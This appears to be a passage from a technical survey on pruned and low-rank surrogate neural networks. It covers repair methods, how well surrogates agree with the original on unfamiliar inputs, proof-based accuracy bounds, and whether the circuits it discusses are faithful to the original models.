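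A new head can scale up features that have shrunk, but it can't recover channels that the ReLUs have set to zero. For example, a channel with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 before its ReLU is positive for about 16 percent of inputs. With 7 percent of the variance left, the standard deviation is 0.27, and the channel is positive for only about one input in 10,000, so its output is almost always zero. Correcting the scale before the ReLU restores the channel.

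Saikumar and Varghese's repair method, REFLOW, restores the variance of the activations without updating any trainable weight. With 80 percent of the weights pruned by magnitude, it raised ImageNet accuracy from under 1 percent to 68.2 percent for ResNet-152, and from under 4.1 percent to 78.9 percent for ResNeXt-101. This kind of repair is attractive for a surrogate because the surviving weights keep their original values, as they do with Wanda.

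Saikumar and Varghese also studied three more elaborate pruning methods, separating the effect of choosing which weights to remove from the effect of adjusting those that remain. On MobileNet, another image classifier, the more elaborate choice of weights gained at most 2 percent over magnitude pruning. Most of the methods' advantage came from the adjustment, and the same kind of adjustment helped magnitude pruning about as much. In the language models, by contrast, Wanda clearly beat magnitude pruning without adjusting any weights.

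Recalibration can't restore what the missing weights contributed. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied pruned networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and recalibrated them by recomputing their stored statistics in one pass over unlabelled training data. In one type of network, this closed 65 percent of the gap to the unpruned model when the first layer had 192 weights left, 55 percent with 96 and 44 percent with 38. In a convolutional network, it cut the number of damaged classes from 17 to one, but the recalibrated network still flagged 33.3 percent of harmless traffic, compared with 28.6 percent for the unpruned one.

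Most language models have no stored normalization statistics to correct, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm calculate their divisor from the current vector. But one can retrain the learned scale applied after the division. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has no biases, retraining only these scales after removing half the weights lowered perplexity from 14.9 to 7.6, compared with 5.1 for the original model.

### Retraining the surviving weights

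Low-rank adapters are a larger repair. Standard LoRA freezes a matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it. In a pruned matrix, adding $BA$ would fill in the zeros. Zimmer and colleagues therefore developed MaskLoRA, which uses

$$W + M \odot (BA),$$

where $M$ is 1 for surviving weights and 0 for removed ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix stays as sparse as before. They compared it with other repairs on OPT-2.7B, which has a perplexity of 12.5 before pruning:

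| Retrained part | Share of parameters trained | Perplexity, 50% removed | Perplexity, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 265 | 7,252 |
| Normalisation parameters | 0.013% | 17.2 | 58.1 |
| Biases | 0.034% | 16.6 | 37.2 |
| MaskLoRA | 0.88% | 15.8 | 25.6 |
| All surviving weights | 100% | 15.6 | 26.9 |

The share of parameters trained is a poor guide to how far the surrogate has moved from the original. MaskLoRA trains under 1 percent as many parameters as the model has, but the product of the matrices it trains can change every surviving weight in the matrices it repairs. Retraining only the biases leaves those weights at their original values.

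Retraining also narrows the gap between pruning methods, just as fine-tuning narrowed the gap between Hsu and colleagues' rankings of singular directions. With 60 percent of OPT-30B's weights removed, perplexity was 11,676 after magnitude pruning, 16.9 after Wanda and 10.7 after SparseGPT. Retraining with MaskLoRA brought these to 13.6, 11.6 and 10.5. A retrained model's performance is therefore weak evidence that the pruning method found the weights that mattered in the original.

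Retraining the full network can restore most of the accuracy lost to severe truncation. Singh and colleagues trained a small network with four convolution layers to about 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, then truncated all four layers, which reduced accuracy to 17.9 percent. One pass through the training data raised it to 76.6 percent, and six passes raised it to 85.9 percent, recovering 94 percent of the lost accuracy. They take the fast recovery as a sign that truncation had not moved the network to a worse region of the loss landscape.

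Another possible explanation is that CIFAR-10 is easy to learn. Training a newly initialised network of the same design for the same six passes would show how much of the 85.9 percent depends on what survived truncation. The layers after the convolutions kept their original weights, which may have given the truncated network a head start, although Singh and colleagues doubt this because accuracy had collapsed even with those layers intact. If retraining doesn't hold the convolutions at their reduced rank, ordinary training steps can restore the missing directions, and the network is then no longer a low-rank surrogate.

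### Matching the original's internal states

Maon and colleagues propose STARFISH, a repair method that trains the pruned network's surviving weights to bring its internal states back to the original's. It runs the original on at most 9,000 unlabelled images and records the output of every block. It then trains the pruned network so that each block's output points in the same direction as the recorded one, as measured by cosine similarity.

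Part of their justification is a theorem about the head. Replacing features $h_i$ with $h'_i$ and the head $A$ with $A'$ changes the logits by $A(h'_i - h_i) + (A' - A)h'_i$. From this, Maon and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \zeta_i \Bigl( \|A(h'_i - h_i)\| + \|(A' - A)h'_i\| \Bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\zeta_i$ depends on how sensitive softmax is to the logit change, and is never more than 1/2. If the surrogate keeps the original head, the right-hand term in the brackets is zero. Bringing the features close to the original's is then enough to guarantee a small KL divergence.

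The theorem does not capture the benefit of a new head, because it adds the sizes of two changes that cancel when the head is good. In the two-feature example, the new head reduces the average squared error in the score from 1 to 0.36, but the squared bracket in the theorem rises from 1 to about 3.0 on average.

Maon and colleagues also trained the surviving weights of DeiT-B, an image classifier that scores 81.7 percent on ImageNet, towards several different targets. These are the accuracies after magnitude pruning and repair:

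| Training target | 50% removed | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74.6 | 56.2 | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Class labels | 69.8 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Original's output probabilities | 73.9 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 60.1 |
| Internal states and output probabilities | 77.5 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Internal states | 81.3 | 80.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |

At 50 percent sparsity, training on labels made the copy worse, with a recovery fraction of −67 percent. The likely cause is overfitting, since a few thousand images are very little data for so many weights. A new head has far fewer weights and should overfit less, but it could still overfit if the fitting set is small. Training on the original's probabilities beat training on labels by 3 to 4 points at every sparsity, so it may be the better choice even if only accuracy matters. The internal states provide many more numbers to match per image, which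 probably explains much of their advantage.

These results are for image classifiers and compare accuracy rather than answer flips. Because this repair trains on internal states, any resemblance between the surrogate's states and the original's afterward may only mean that the training worked. Evidence about mechanism therefore has to come from a different measurement.

### Information that the model's own head ignores

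A new head can also use information that the old one ignored, by giving weight to feature directions that the old head mapped to zero. A head with ten classes and 512 features maps at least 502 independent directions to zero, so the features can differ along any of them without changing its output.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured this in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, applied seven methods meant to make it forget one of the ten classes, and then froze each network and fitted a new linear head using the original labels of all ten classes. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for four of the methods and two reference networks:

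| Network | Own head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0.0% | 45.1% |

The POUR-P network's own outputs showed complete forgetting of the class, but a new head could still identify the class most of the time. POUR-P is the closest of these methods to truncation because it projects the last features and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

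The network in the bottom row had never been trained to recognise the forgotten class, but a new head still identified it 45 percent of the time. Features learned for other purposes apparently separate it fairly well, so only accuracy above 45 percent is evidence that something survived unlearning. POUR-P preserved 72 percent of the margin between that baseline and the original's 98.2 percent, while SCRUB preserved 2 percent. Yong and colleagues found by other measures that SCRUB's features still differed from those of retrained networks, so accuracy close to the baseline does not prove that the features match.

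Likewise, if a new head restores a surrogate's accuracy, the surviving features contain enough information for the task, but the original may not have used that information. In the two-feature example, the repaired surrogate uses only feature 1, which the original ignored.

### Controls for a retrained head

The first control is to fit a new head to the original model, with the same data and settings. Suppose the original scores 80 percent, the surrogate 60 and the repaired surrogate 75. The repair recovers 15 of the 20 lost points, a recovery fraction of 75 percent. If a new head raises the original to 85 percent, perhaps because the fitting data resemble the test data more than the original training data do, then some of the surrogate's gain does not come from repairing damage. Measured against 85 percent, the recovery fraction is 60 percent.

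This control also shows how many answers change because of the new head alone. If refitting the original model's head changes 4 percent of its answers, and a repaired surrogate changes 6 percent, many of the surrogate's changes may come from the refitting rather than the approximation. In the unlearning experiment, a new head on the original changed accuracy on the forgotten class by only half a point. Zimmer and colleagues found no benefit from retraining unpruned language models on the same text, so the gains they got from retraining pruned models do reflect repair.

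A head fitted to an untrained network of the same design shows how much the fitting can achieve without anything the original learned. Suppose a new head raises the accuracy of a collapsed ten-class surrogate from 10 to 55 percent, and a head on random features reaches 40 percent. Only 15 of the 45 points gained are evidence that the surrogate kept something from the original's training. Other small repairs need the same control. Zimmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which training only the normalisation parameters gave a network of frozen random weights significant accuracy. The comparison with random truncation is also worth repeating with a new head on each copy.

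A final check is to count how many of the original's errors the surrogate repeats exactly, before and after the repair. Suppose the original gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the unrepaired surrogate gives the same wrong answer on 180 of them. If a head fitted to labels raises accuracy but lowers that count to 140, it has improved the classifier by making it less like the original on those questions. If a head fitted to the original's outputs raises the count to 210, the repaired surrogate predicts the original's mistakes better than the unrepaired one did.

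## Where agreement breaks: rare, hard and unfamiliar inputs

A high overall rate of agreement can hide a group of inputs on which the surrogate does badly. If the surrogate disagrees with the original model on 40 percent of the inputs in a group that makes up 2 percent of the test set, and on 1 percent of the rest, the overall disagreement rate is under 2 percent. Anyone using the surrogate to predict the original model's behavior in unusual situations needs the 40 percent figure, and an ordinary test set may contain too few such inputs to reveal it.

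### Brackets nested in new ways

Friedman and colleagues designed their bracket experiment to test surrogates on unfamiliar inputs. Their sequences use 20 types of bracket, and the model has to predict which type closes next. Two sequences have the same structure if they open and close brackets in the same order, as `([])[]` and `{()}{}` do. The models were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and vectors of 32 numbers, trained on 200,000 sequences nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partner:

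| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original |
|---|---|
| Familiar structure, different bracket types | 100% |
| New structure, nested up to ten deep | Nearly 100% |
| Nested more deeply than in training | About 75% |

The first attention layer appears to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by projecting its keys and queries onto their leading singular directions. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 percent of the familiar structures. It disagreed much more often on new structures, although the original still got almost all of them right. Its attention pattern also moved further from the original's on new structures, so narrower margins at the output can't fully explain the disagreement.

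Part of the cause seems to be that the copy tracked whether the depth was odd or even but lost some of the exact depth. This is often enough on simple structures. After `([]`, the next closing bracket must match the round one, which opened at depth 1. The square one opened at depth 2, so odd or even depth is enough to tell them apart. After `([{}]`, the round bracket must again be closed next, but the curly one opened more recently and at depth 3, which is also odd. A model that tracked only odd or even depth would choose the curly bracket. When the simplified copies attended to the wrong position, it was usually an even number of places from the right one, as this explanation predicts.

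On the deepest sequences, a copy with eight directions sometimes failed at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. At familiar depths, the two made similar mistakes, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. The copy could therefore help explain some of the original's errors at familiar depths, but not its behaviour at greater depths.

### Copying names in unfamiliar programming languages

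Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages.

The gap was small for spaces and reserved words, which a model can mostly predict from nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one attention head from 64 directions to 16 cut agreement on those repeated names to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on an unfamiliar language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Its smaller directions apparently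 matter more for copying when the surrounding code is unfamiliar.

Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no clear gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that real code, unlike the artificial sequences, contains other clues to which bracket comes next. An input can therefore be unfamiliar in one respect without clearly reducing the surrogate's agreement with the original model, and a single unfamiliar test set isn't enough to check that agreement.

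### What carries over to truncated weights

These experiments truncate activations, not weights. For keys, though, the two are equivalent. If the columns of $U_r$ are the directions kept, each projected key is

$$U_r U_r^\top (W_K x) = (U_r U_r^\top W_K)\, x ,$$

which is the key that a weight matrix of rank $r$ would produce. The same holds for queries. The new matrix has the form that whitened truncation gives, except that Friedman and colleagues chose one set of directions for keys and queries together. Their warning therefore applies directly to surrogates that use calibration data to truncate attention matrices.

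Plain SVD of the weights uses no calibration data, so it can't favour familiar inputs the way calibrated methods can, but it can still drop directions that unfamiliar inputs need. In a model with rotary position embeddings, projecting the keys after the rotation is not equivalent to changing the weight matrix, because no single weight matrix has the same effect at every position.

The gaps are unlikely to be the same size in other settings, because the models were tiny and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit, a group of components that work together, might cause larger gaps.

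### Copies that do better than the original

The simplified copy of the bracket model that outperformed the original put all of the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring position. Multiplying $W_Q$ by a very large number would have nearly the same effect. The copy agreed closely with the original except on the most deeply nested sequences, where the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most attention but gave other positions enough to make its answer wrong. This simplification uses no calibration data, so gaps in such data can't explain the mismatch.

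Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, found gains on unfamiliar inputs from removing whole layers. They used TALE, a method that repeatedly removes whichever layer's removal most improves accuracy on validation data, and stops when no removal helps. In a controlled test, a 12-layer transformer saw examples of a straight line $y = ax + b$ and had to predict further points. During training, $a$ and $b$ lay between −1 and 1. These are the average squared errors:

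| Range of $a$ and $b$ | Original | Copy pruned for the wider range |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, as in training | 0.000008 | 0.011770 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.040535 | 0.034397 |

The pruned copy was 15 percent better on the wider range but about 1,500 times worse on the familiar one. With validation data from the familiar range, TALE could not remove any layer without loss.

Large language models showed a similar pattern. A Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on mathematics scored 87.5 percent on the MATH500 test, and removing layers never improved that score. On questions from MMLU, removing layers raised accuracy from 36.7 to 44.1 percent, so at least 7.4 percent of the answers changed.

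The language-model evidence is weaker than the regression evidence. The paper describes the unfamiliar test as the whole of MMLU in one place and as only its mathematics questions in another, and those questions would probably be familiar to a mathematics model. TALE also chose the layers using validation data from the unfamiliar task. Like LASER's gains, these results show how much a copy can improve when someone selects it for accuracy on that task, not how a surrogate built without such data would perform.

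### Why rare and difficult features can disappear first

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes for the gaps. The calibration data may not contain the feature that unfamiliar inputs depend on, or the feature may be present but account for little of the variation between activations. In the second case, a truncation that keeps the directions of greatest variance would drop the feature even with good calibration data.

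In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested how much variance different features occupy when a network uses them all equally. They trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

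When they kept only the top two principal components of that layer (its directions of greatest variance), accuracy on the easy answer stayed perfect, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. The hard answer needed at least four components. Adding more easy tasks during training moved the hard feature into components with even less variance. Removing the top components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy answer than on the hard one.

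The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the hard answer by pushing the activations along that feature's direction, and this took a smaller push than reversing the easy answer. Similarly, the smallest directions of the unembedding had little effect on the logits in general but a large effect on the choice between likely tokens.

Rare features also occupied less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Part of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the activations along some direction whenever it is present, and it is present in a share $p$ of inputs. The variance along that direction is $p(1-p)$:

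| Share of inputs with the feature | Variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |

The rarest feature would have to be about five times as strong to have the same variance as the most common one. A calibration set in which half the inputs contain the rare feature would remove this disadvantage without changing the model.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Image classifiers (ResNets) trained on pictures of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn. The small networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Lampinen and colleagues offer their result as a possible explanation of the bracket experiment, but did not test it on the models in that experiment.

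It may also apply less to pruning than to truncation, since rarely active features survived pruning better than frequently active ones in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. The difference may arise because pruning scores individual weights rather than the variance along a direction.

### What pruned image classifiers lose

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for the images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and pruned the smallest weights during training. For each image, they compared the most common label among the pruned networks with that among 30 unpruned ones. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

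| Networks | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.7% | | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |

The bottom row is a baseline, because rounding to 16 bits should hardly change a network. Most of the roughly 2,000 changed labels in that row probably come from close votes between two groups of networks. The significance test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. Removing 30 percent of the weights therefore had little clear effect, while removing 70 or 90 percent did selective damage that is not apparent from the small drop in accuracy.

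The affected images were difficult even for unpruned networks, which were right only 39.8 percent of the time on a sample of them. Some of this low accuracy follows from how the images were selected, since two groups that choose different labels can't both be right. But 85 people who examined a mixture of affected and unaffected images also found differences in the images themselves. They judged that 44 percent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the unaffected ones. They considered the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the unaffected ones.

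Damage also varied with the kind of distortion. At 90 percent sparsity, the relative drop in accuracy from the unpruned networks was 40 percent on images with one kind of noise but only 8 percent on images with altered brightness.

Hooker and colleagues compared groups of separately trained networks, so their counts don't show how far a surrogate departs from the network it came from. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Lost in Pruning*, with a separately trained network as a baseline. In each of 2,000 small photographs, they found the 10 percent of pixels that mattered most to the original network. Its pruned copies could make confident predictions from those pixels alone, but the separately trained network could not. When they added noise to the images, the pruned copies also chose the original's label more often than the separate network did. This similarity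 persisted even though they retrained all the remaining weights after each round of pruning, but it weakened as they pruned more.

The copies were nevertheless more fragile than their originals. Liebenwein and colleagues measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell more than half a point below the original's:

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
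| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, on ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

These are averages over many kinds of corruption. For some kinds of noise, almost none of ResNet20's weights could be pruned. VGG16 and WRN16-8 looked equally easy to prune on clean images, so a test on clean images could not have revealed which was more fragile. Including some corruptions in training and retraining made the results on other corruptions more stable, but a few remained poor. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if the inputs may change unexpectedly.

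### Facts, context and refusals in language models

Language models lose some abilities sooner than others as they are made smaller. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that reducing a model's size by more than 30 percent significantly impaired its recall of facts from training. Reductions of 60 to 70 percent largely preserved its ability to use information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a long text. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, which suggests that fact recall suffers from having fewer weights, regardless of which ones pruning removes.

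LASER improved recall of rare facts, but it changed only one matrix, selected because the change helped, while Jin and colleagues reduced the whole model. A surrogate may therefore agree closely with the original on a test whose prompts contain the answers, even though its recall has already deteriorated. Preserving the use of context also doesn't guarantee long reasoning, as the Wanda-pruned Qwen3-32B collapsed on competition mathematics.

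Averages can also hide changes in safety-related behaviour. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models on 13 social-bias benchmarks. Up to 21 percent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased, although overall bias scores moved by less than 2 percent. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, which fits the link between narrow margins and flips. Effects on demographic groups differed by up to 18.6 percent.

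Those models were quantized, and pruned ones may be worse. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) compares small language models on robustness, privacy and ethics, and recommends quantization over pruning for preserving trustworthiness. Hooker and colleagues similarly found that 8-bit rounding affected far fewer classes in image classifiers than heavy pruning did. Neither comparison included truncated SVD.

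A refusal test needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a surrogate that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful requests but often disagree with the original on other prompts. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, includes both kinds, along with attempts to trick the model into misbehaving.

### A protocol for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers should define the unfamiliar inputs by a property such as length, language, source or nesting depth, and set them aside before fitting anything. If they instead search for inputs on which a finished surrogate fails, they will find some but won't know how common they are. They also need two unfamiliar sets, one for choosing the rank or the repair and another for the final test. A separate final test is especially important for a retrained head, since the two-feature example showed that a repair can fail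 when a correlation changes.

Apart from being unfamiliar, the inputs in the unfamiliar set should be as similar as possible to those in the familiar set. In the bracket experiment, all sequences with familiar structures had at most 30 brackets. Friedman and colleagues therefore reported results for new structures of up to 32 brackets separately from those for longer ones, so that length could not explain the whole gap.

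Results should be reported separately for each group, with the number of inputs and the flips in each direction. If a surrogate flips 5 percent of answers, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a group of 200 inputs, which is too large to distinguish 5 percent from 7. With 5,000 inputs, it falls to 0.3 points. When there are many groups, some will look unusually bad by chance, like the 50 false alarms expected among the ImageNet classes.

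Predictions may also flip more often on unfamiliar inputs because the original has narrower margins on them. To check this, one can add random noise to the same weights in a copy of the original, choosing the noise level so that the copy's KL divergence on familiar inputs matches the surrogate's. Suppose the noisy copy's flip rate rises from 2 percent on familiar inputs to 5 percent on unfamiliar ones, while the surrogate's rises from 2 to 15 percent. The extra 10 points suggest that the approximation removed something the original uses on unfamiliar inputs.

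The next step is to rebuild the surrogate at the same rank with different calibration data. If adding some unfamiliar inputs to the calibration set closes the gap, the original set lacked something the surrogate needed. If the gap remains, the rank may be too low to hold everything the model uses, in which case a higher rank should help. Testing on the second unfamiliar set then shows whether the improvement extends beyond the kind of input added.

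One can also compare the directions that two calibration sets select. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the $r$ directions kept in each case, out of $n$, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2}{r} .$$

The overlap equals 1 when both sets select the same subspace, and averages $r/n$ for unrelated subspaces. With 16 directions out of 64, that average is 0.25, and an overlap near it would mean that the choice of subspace depends more on the calibration data than on the weights.

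Sharma, Naim and colleagues show how strongly the data can affect a low-rank description of a layer. They fitted a matrix to the inputs and outputs of one layer in their mathematics model, first on mathematics questions and then on religion questions. On mathematics, the layer lengthened a typical vector by a factor of 1.22, and its changes were spread over about 34 directions. On religion, with the same weights, the factor was 8.49 and nearly all the change lay along one direction. A low-rank description fitted to the religion questions would have been accurate for those questions but misleading for mathematics.

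### Proving a bound over all inputs

Testing a finite sample of inputs cannot rule out failures on untested ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove a minimum accuracy over every possible input. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output.

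There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out does as much harm as possible:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
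| Simplify further, without low-rank approximation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Low-rank attention scores, refined error bound | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Low-rank attention scores, error bound from singular values | 28.4% | 4 million |

The low-rank proofs use the matrix of attention scores between every pair of numbers. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is 13, so a rank-one approximation keeps more than 99.999 percent of the energy. The guarantee is still weak, because a singular value of 13 allows two entries in the same row of the error matrix to differ by up to $13\sqrt2 \approx 18.4$, or 3.25 after the attention formula divides by $\sqrt{32}$. The attention score rises by only about 1.24 from one number to the next, so this bound can't rule out the model attending more to a number one or two below the largest. Gross and colleagues more than doubled the guarantee with a tighter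 bound on differences within a row.

Approximating each of the matrices behind the scores separately was much worse. The error bound had to allow for the worst case, in which the matrices' small errors reinforce each other, so it was orders of magnitude above the real error and gave no useful guarantee. Bounds for many layers in a row are loose for the same reason.

Across the 151 models, the better a rank-one matrix approximated the score matrix, the tighter the bounds tended to be from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs as a test of how accurate and simple an explanation of a network is. It also lists further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

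These proofs bound the original's accuracy but not its agreement with a surrogate. A similar proof for the surrogate would let us bound their agreement too. If each question has one right answer, and the original is right on at least a share $a$ of all inputs and the surrogate on at least a share $b$, then both are right, and therefore agree, on at least $a + b - 1$ of inputs. For example, if each were guaranteed to be right on at least 95.3 percent of inputs, they would agree on at least 90.6 percent.

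Even a guarantee that covers all inputs only bounds average accuracy. A minimum accuracy of 95.3 percent leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs on which the model could be wrong, and the proof doesn't show that these are unimportant. The method is also far from practical for language models. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token texts, and the shorter proofs rely on a detailed understanding of a model without MLPs or normalisation. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case, which would make larger models more tractable but give up the guarantee.

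## Testing whether the copy computes in the same way

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. Networks A and B both find the larger of two numbers:

$$A(x,y) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x), \qquad B(x,y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

For the inputs 3 and 5, networks A and B both output 5, but A's hidden neuron has the value 2 and B's has the value 0. Setting that neuron to zero changes A's output to 3 and leaves B's at 5. Comparing the outputs of the unmodified networks can't distinguish them, so evidence about how they compute has to come from inspecting or changing their internal values.

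### Learned replacements that take a different route

Olah builds a small example with a transcoder, a sparse component that reads a layer's input and learns to predict its output. The original layer outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. On varied inputs, the transcoder learns the correct parts, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. When 5 percent of the training inputs are the same list, $p = (1,1,1,0,\dots,0)$, it also learns a feature for that list alone:

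$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, this feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three positions for $p$. If the third input drops to 0.5, the absolute values are 1, 1 and 0.5, but the feature outputs 0.5 in all three positions. The transcoder has memorised $p$, which the original layer treats like any other input.

The two differ in their Jacobians, the matrices of rates at which each output changes with each input. At $p$, each output of the original depends only on its own input, while the memorised feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah penalises the squared difference between the Jacobians $J$ and $J'$, which one can estimate without computing either matrix in full:

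$$\|J - J'\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|Jv - J'v\|^2,$$

where $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1. In this example the penalty removed the memorised feature. The same quantity can serve as a test of a surrogate's layers, although Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where some small parts of the Jacobian may be by-products of many features sharing the same neurons.

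*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar failure in a toy two-layer network. The first layer computes whether input $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder's early features can write directly to the outputs of later layers. The transcoder for this network computed the final answer straight from the inputs and never used its second layer, yet it was right on all 16 possible inputs. The sparsity penalty encourages this because reusing an active feature in a later layer adds less to the penalty than activating another one. Erasing the first layer's results before they reach the second layer would break the original network but not the transcoder.

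A surrogate made by deleting parts of the original can't add connections like these, but it can still use a method that the original did not, especially when an optimiser chooses what to delete.

### Finding a circuit by training a mask

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with very few connections on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a string.

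Each node in a model was given an on-off switch to find the circuit, the part of the model that performs a task. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to an entry of the residual stream. An optimiser set the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were switched off were held at their average value over the pretraining data. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in comparable dense models.

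The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether each circuit was necessary by removing only its nodes from the full model. This severely damaged the model's performance on the task. In a more convincing test, they used the circuit for nested lists to predict an error that pruning was not designed to reproduce. This circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

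Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. The pruned models' confidence was also often wrong, so the researchers fitted a new scale and shift for the logits. This amounts to retraining the head very slightly, and they say it's unclear whether doing so is principled in general.

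### A small circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, applied a close variant of this pruning method to two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", and the same sentence about Mia with "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough for this task. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the stories would teach a model this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a typical probability of about 95 percent.

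Cancellation is one way this can happen. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score of "is" after a male name, and another subtracts 3 in the same cases, so together they don't affect the original model's output. Switching off only the second node raises the score of "is" by 3 after male names. There are more than $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000, so an optimiser has many such combinations to choose from. Drori also cites earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

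The circuits for sensible tasks also had problems. One attention head attended from the last word to the name in the original model, but spread its attention evenly over every word in the pruned model. The head still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names, so the other words contributed almost nothing. A reader of this circuit would miss that the original model attends specifically to the name.

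Other nodes changed roles. In one circuit, a node's activation separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. Another node responded to female names in the pruned model and to male names in the original.

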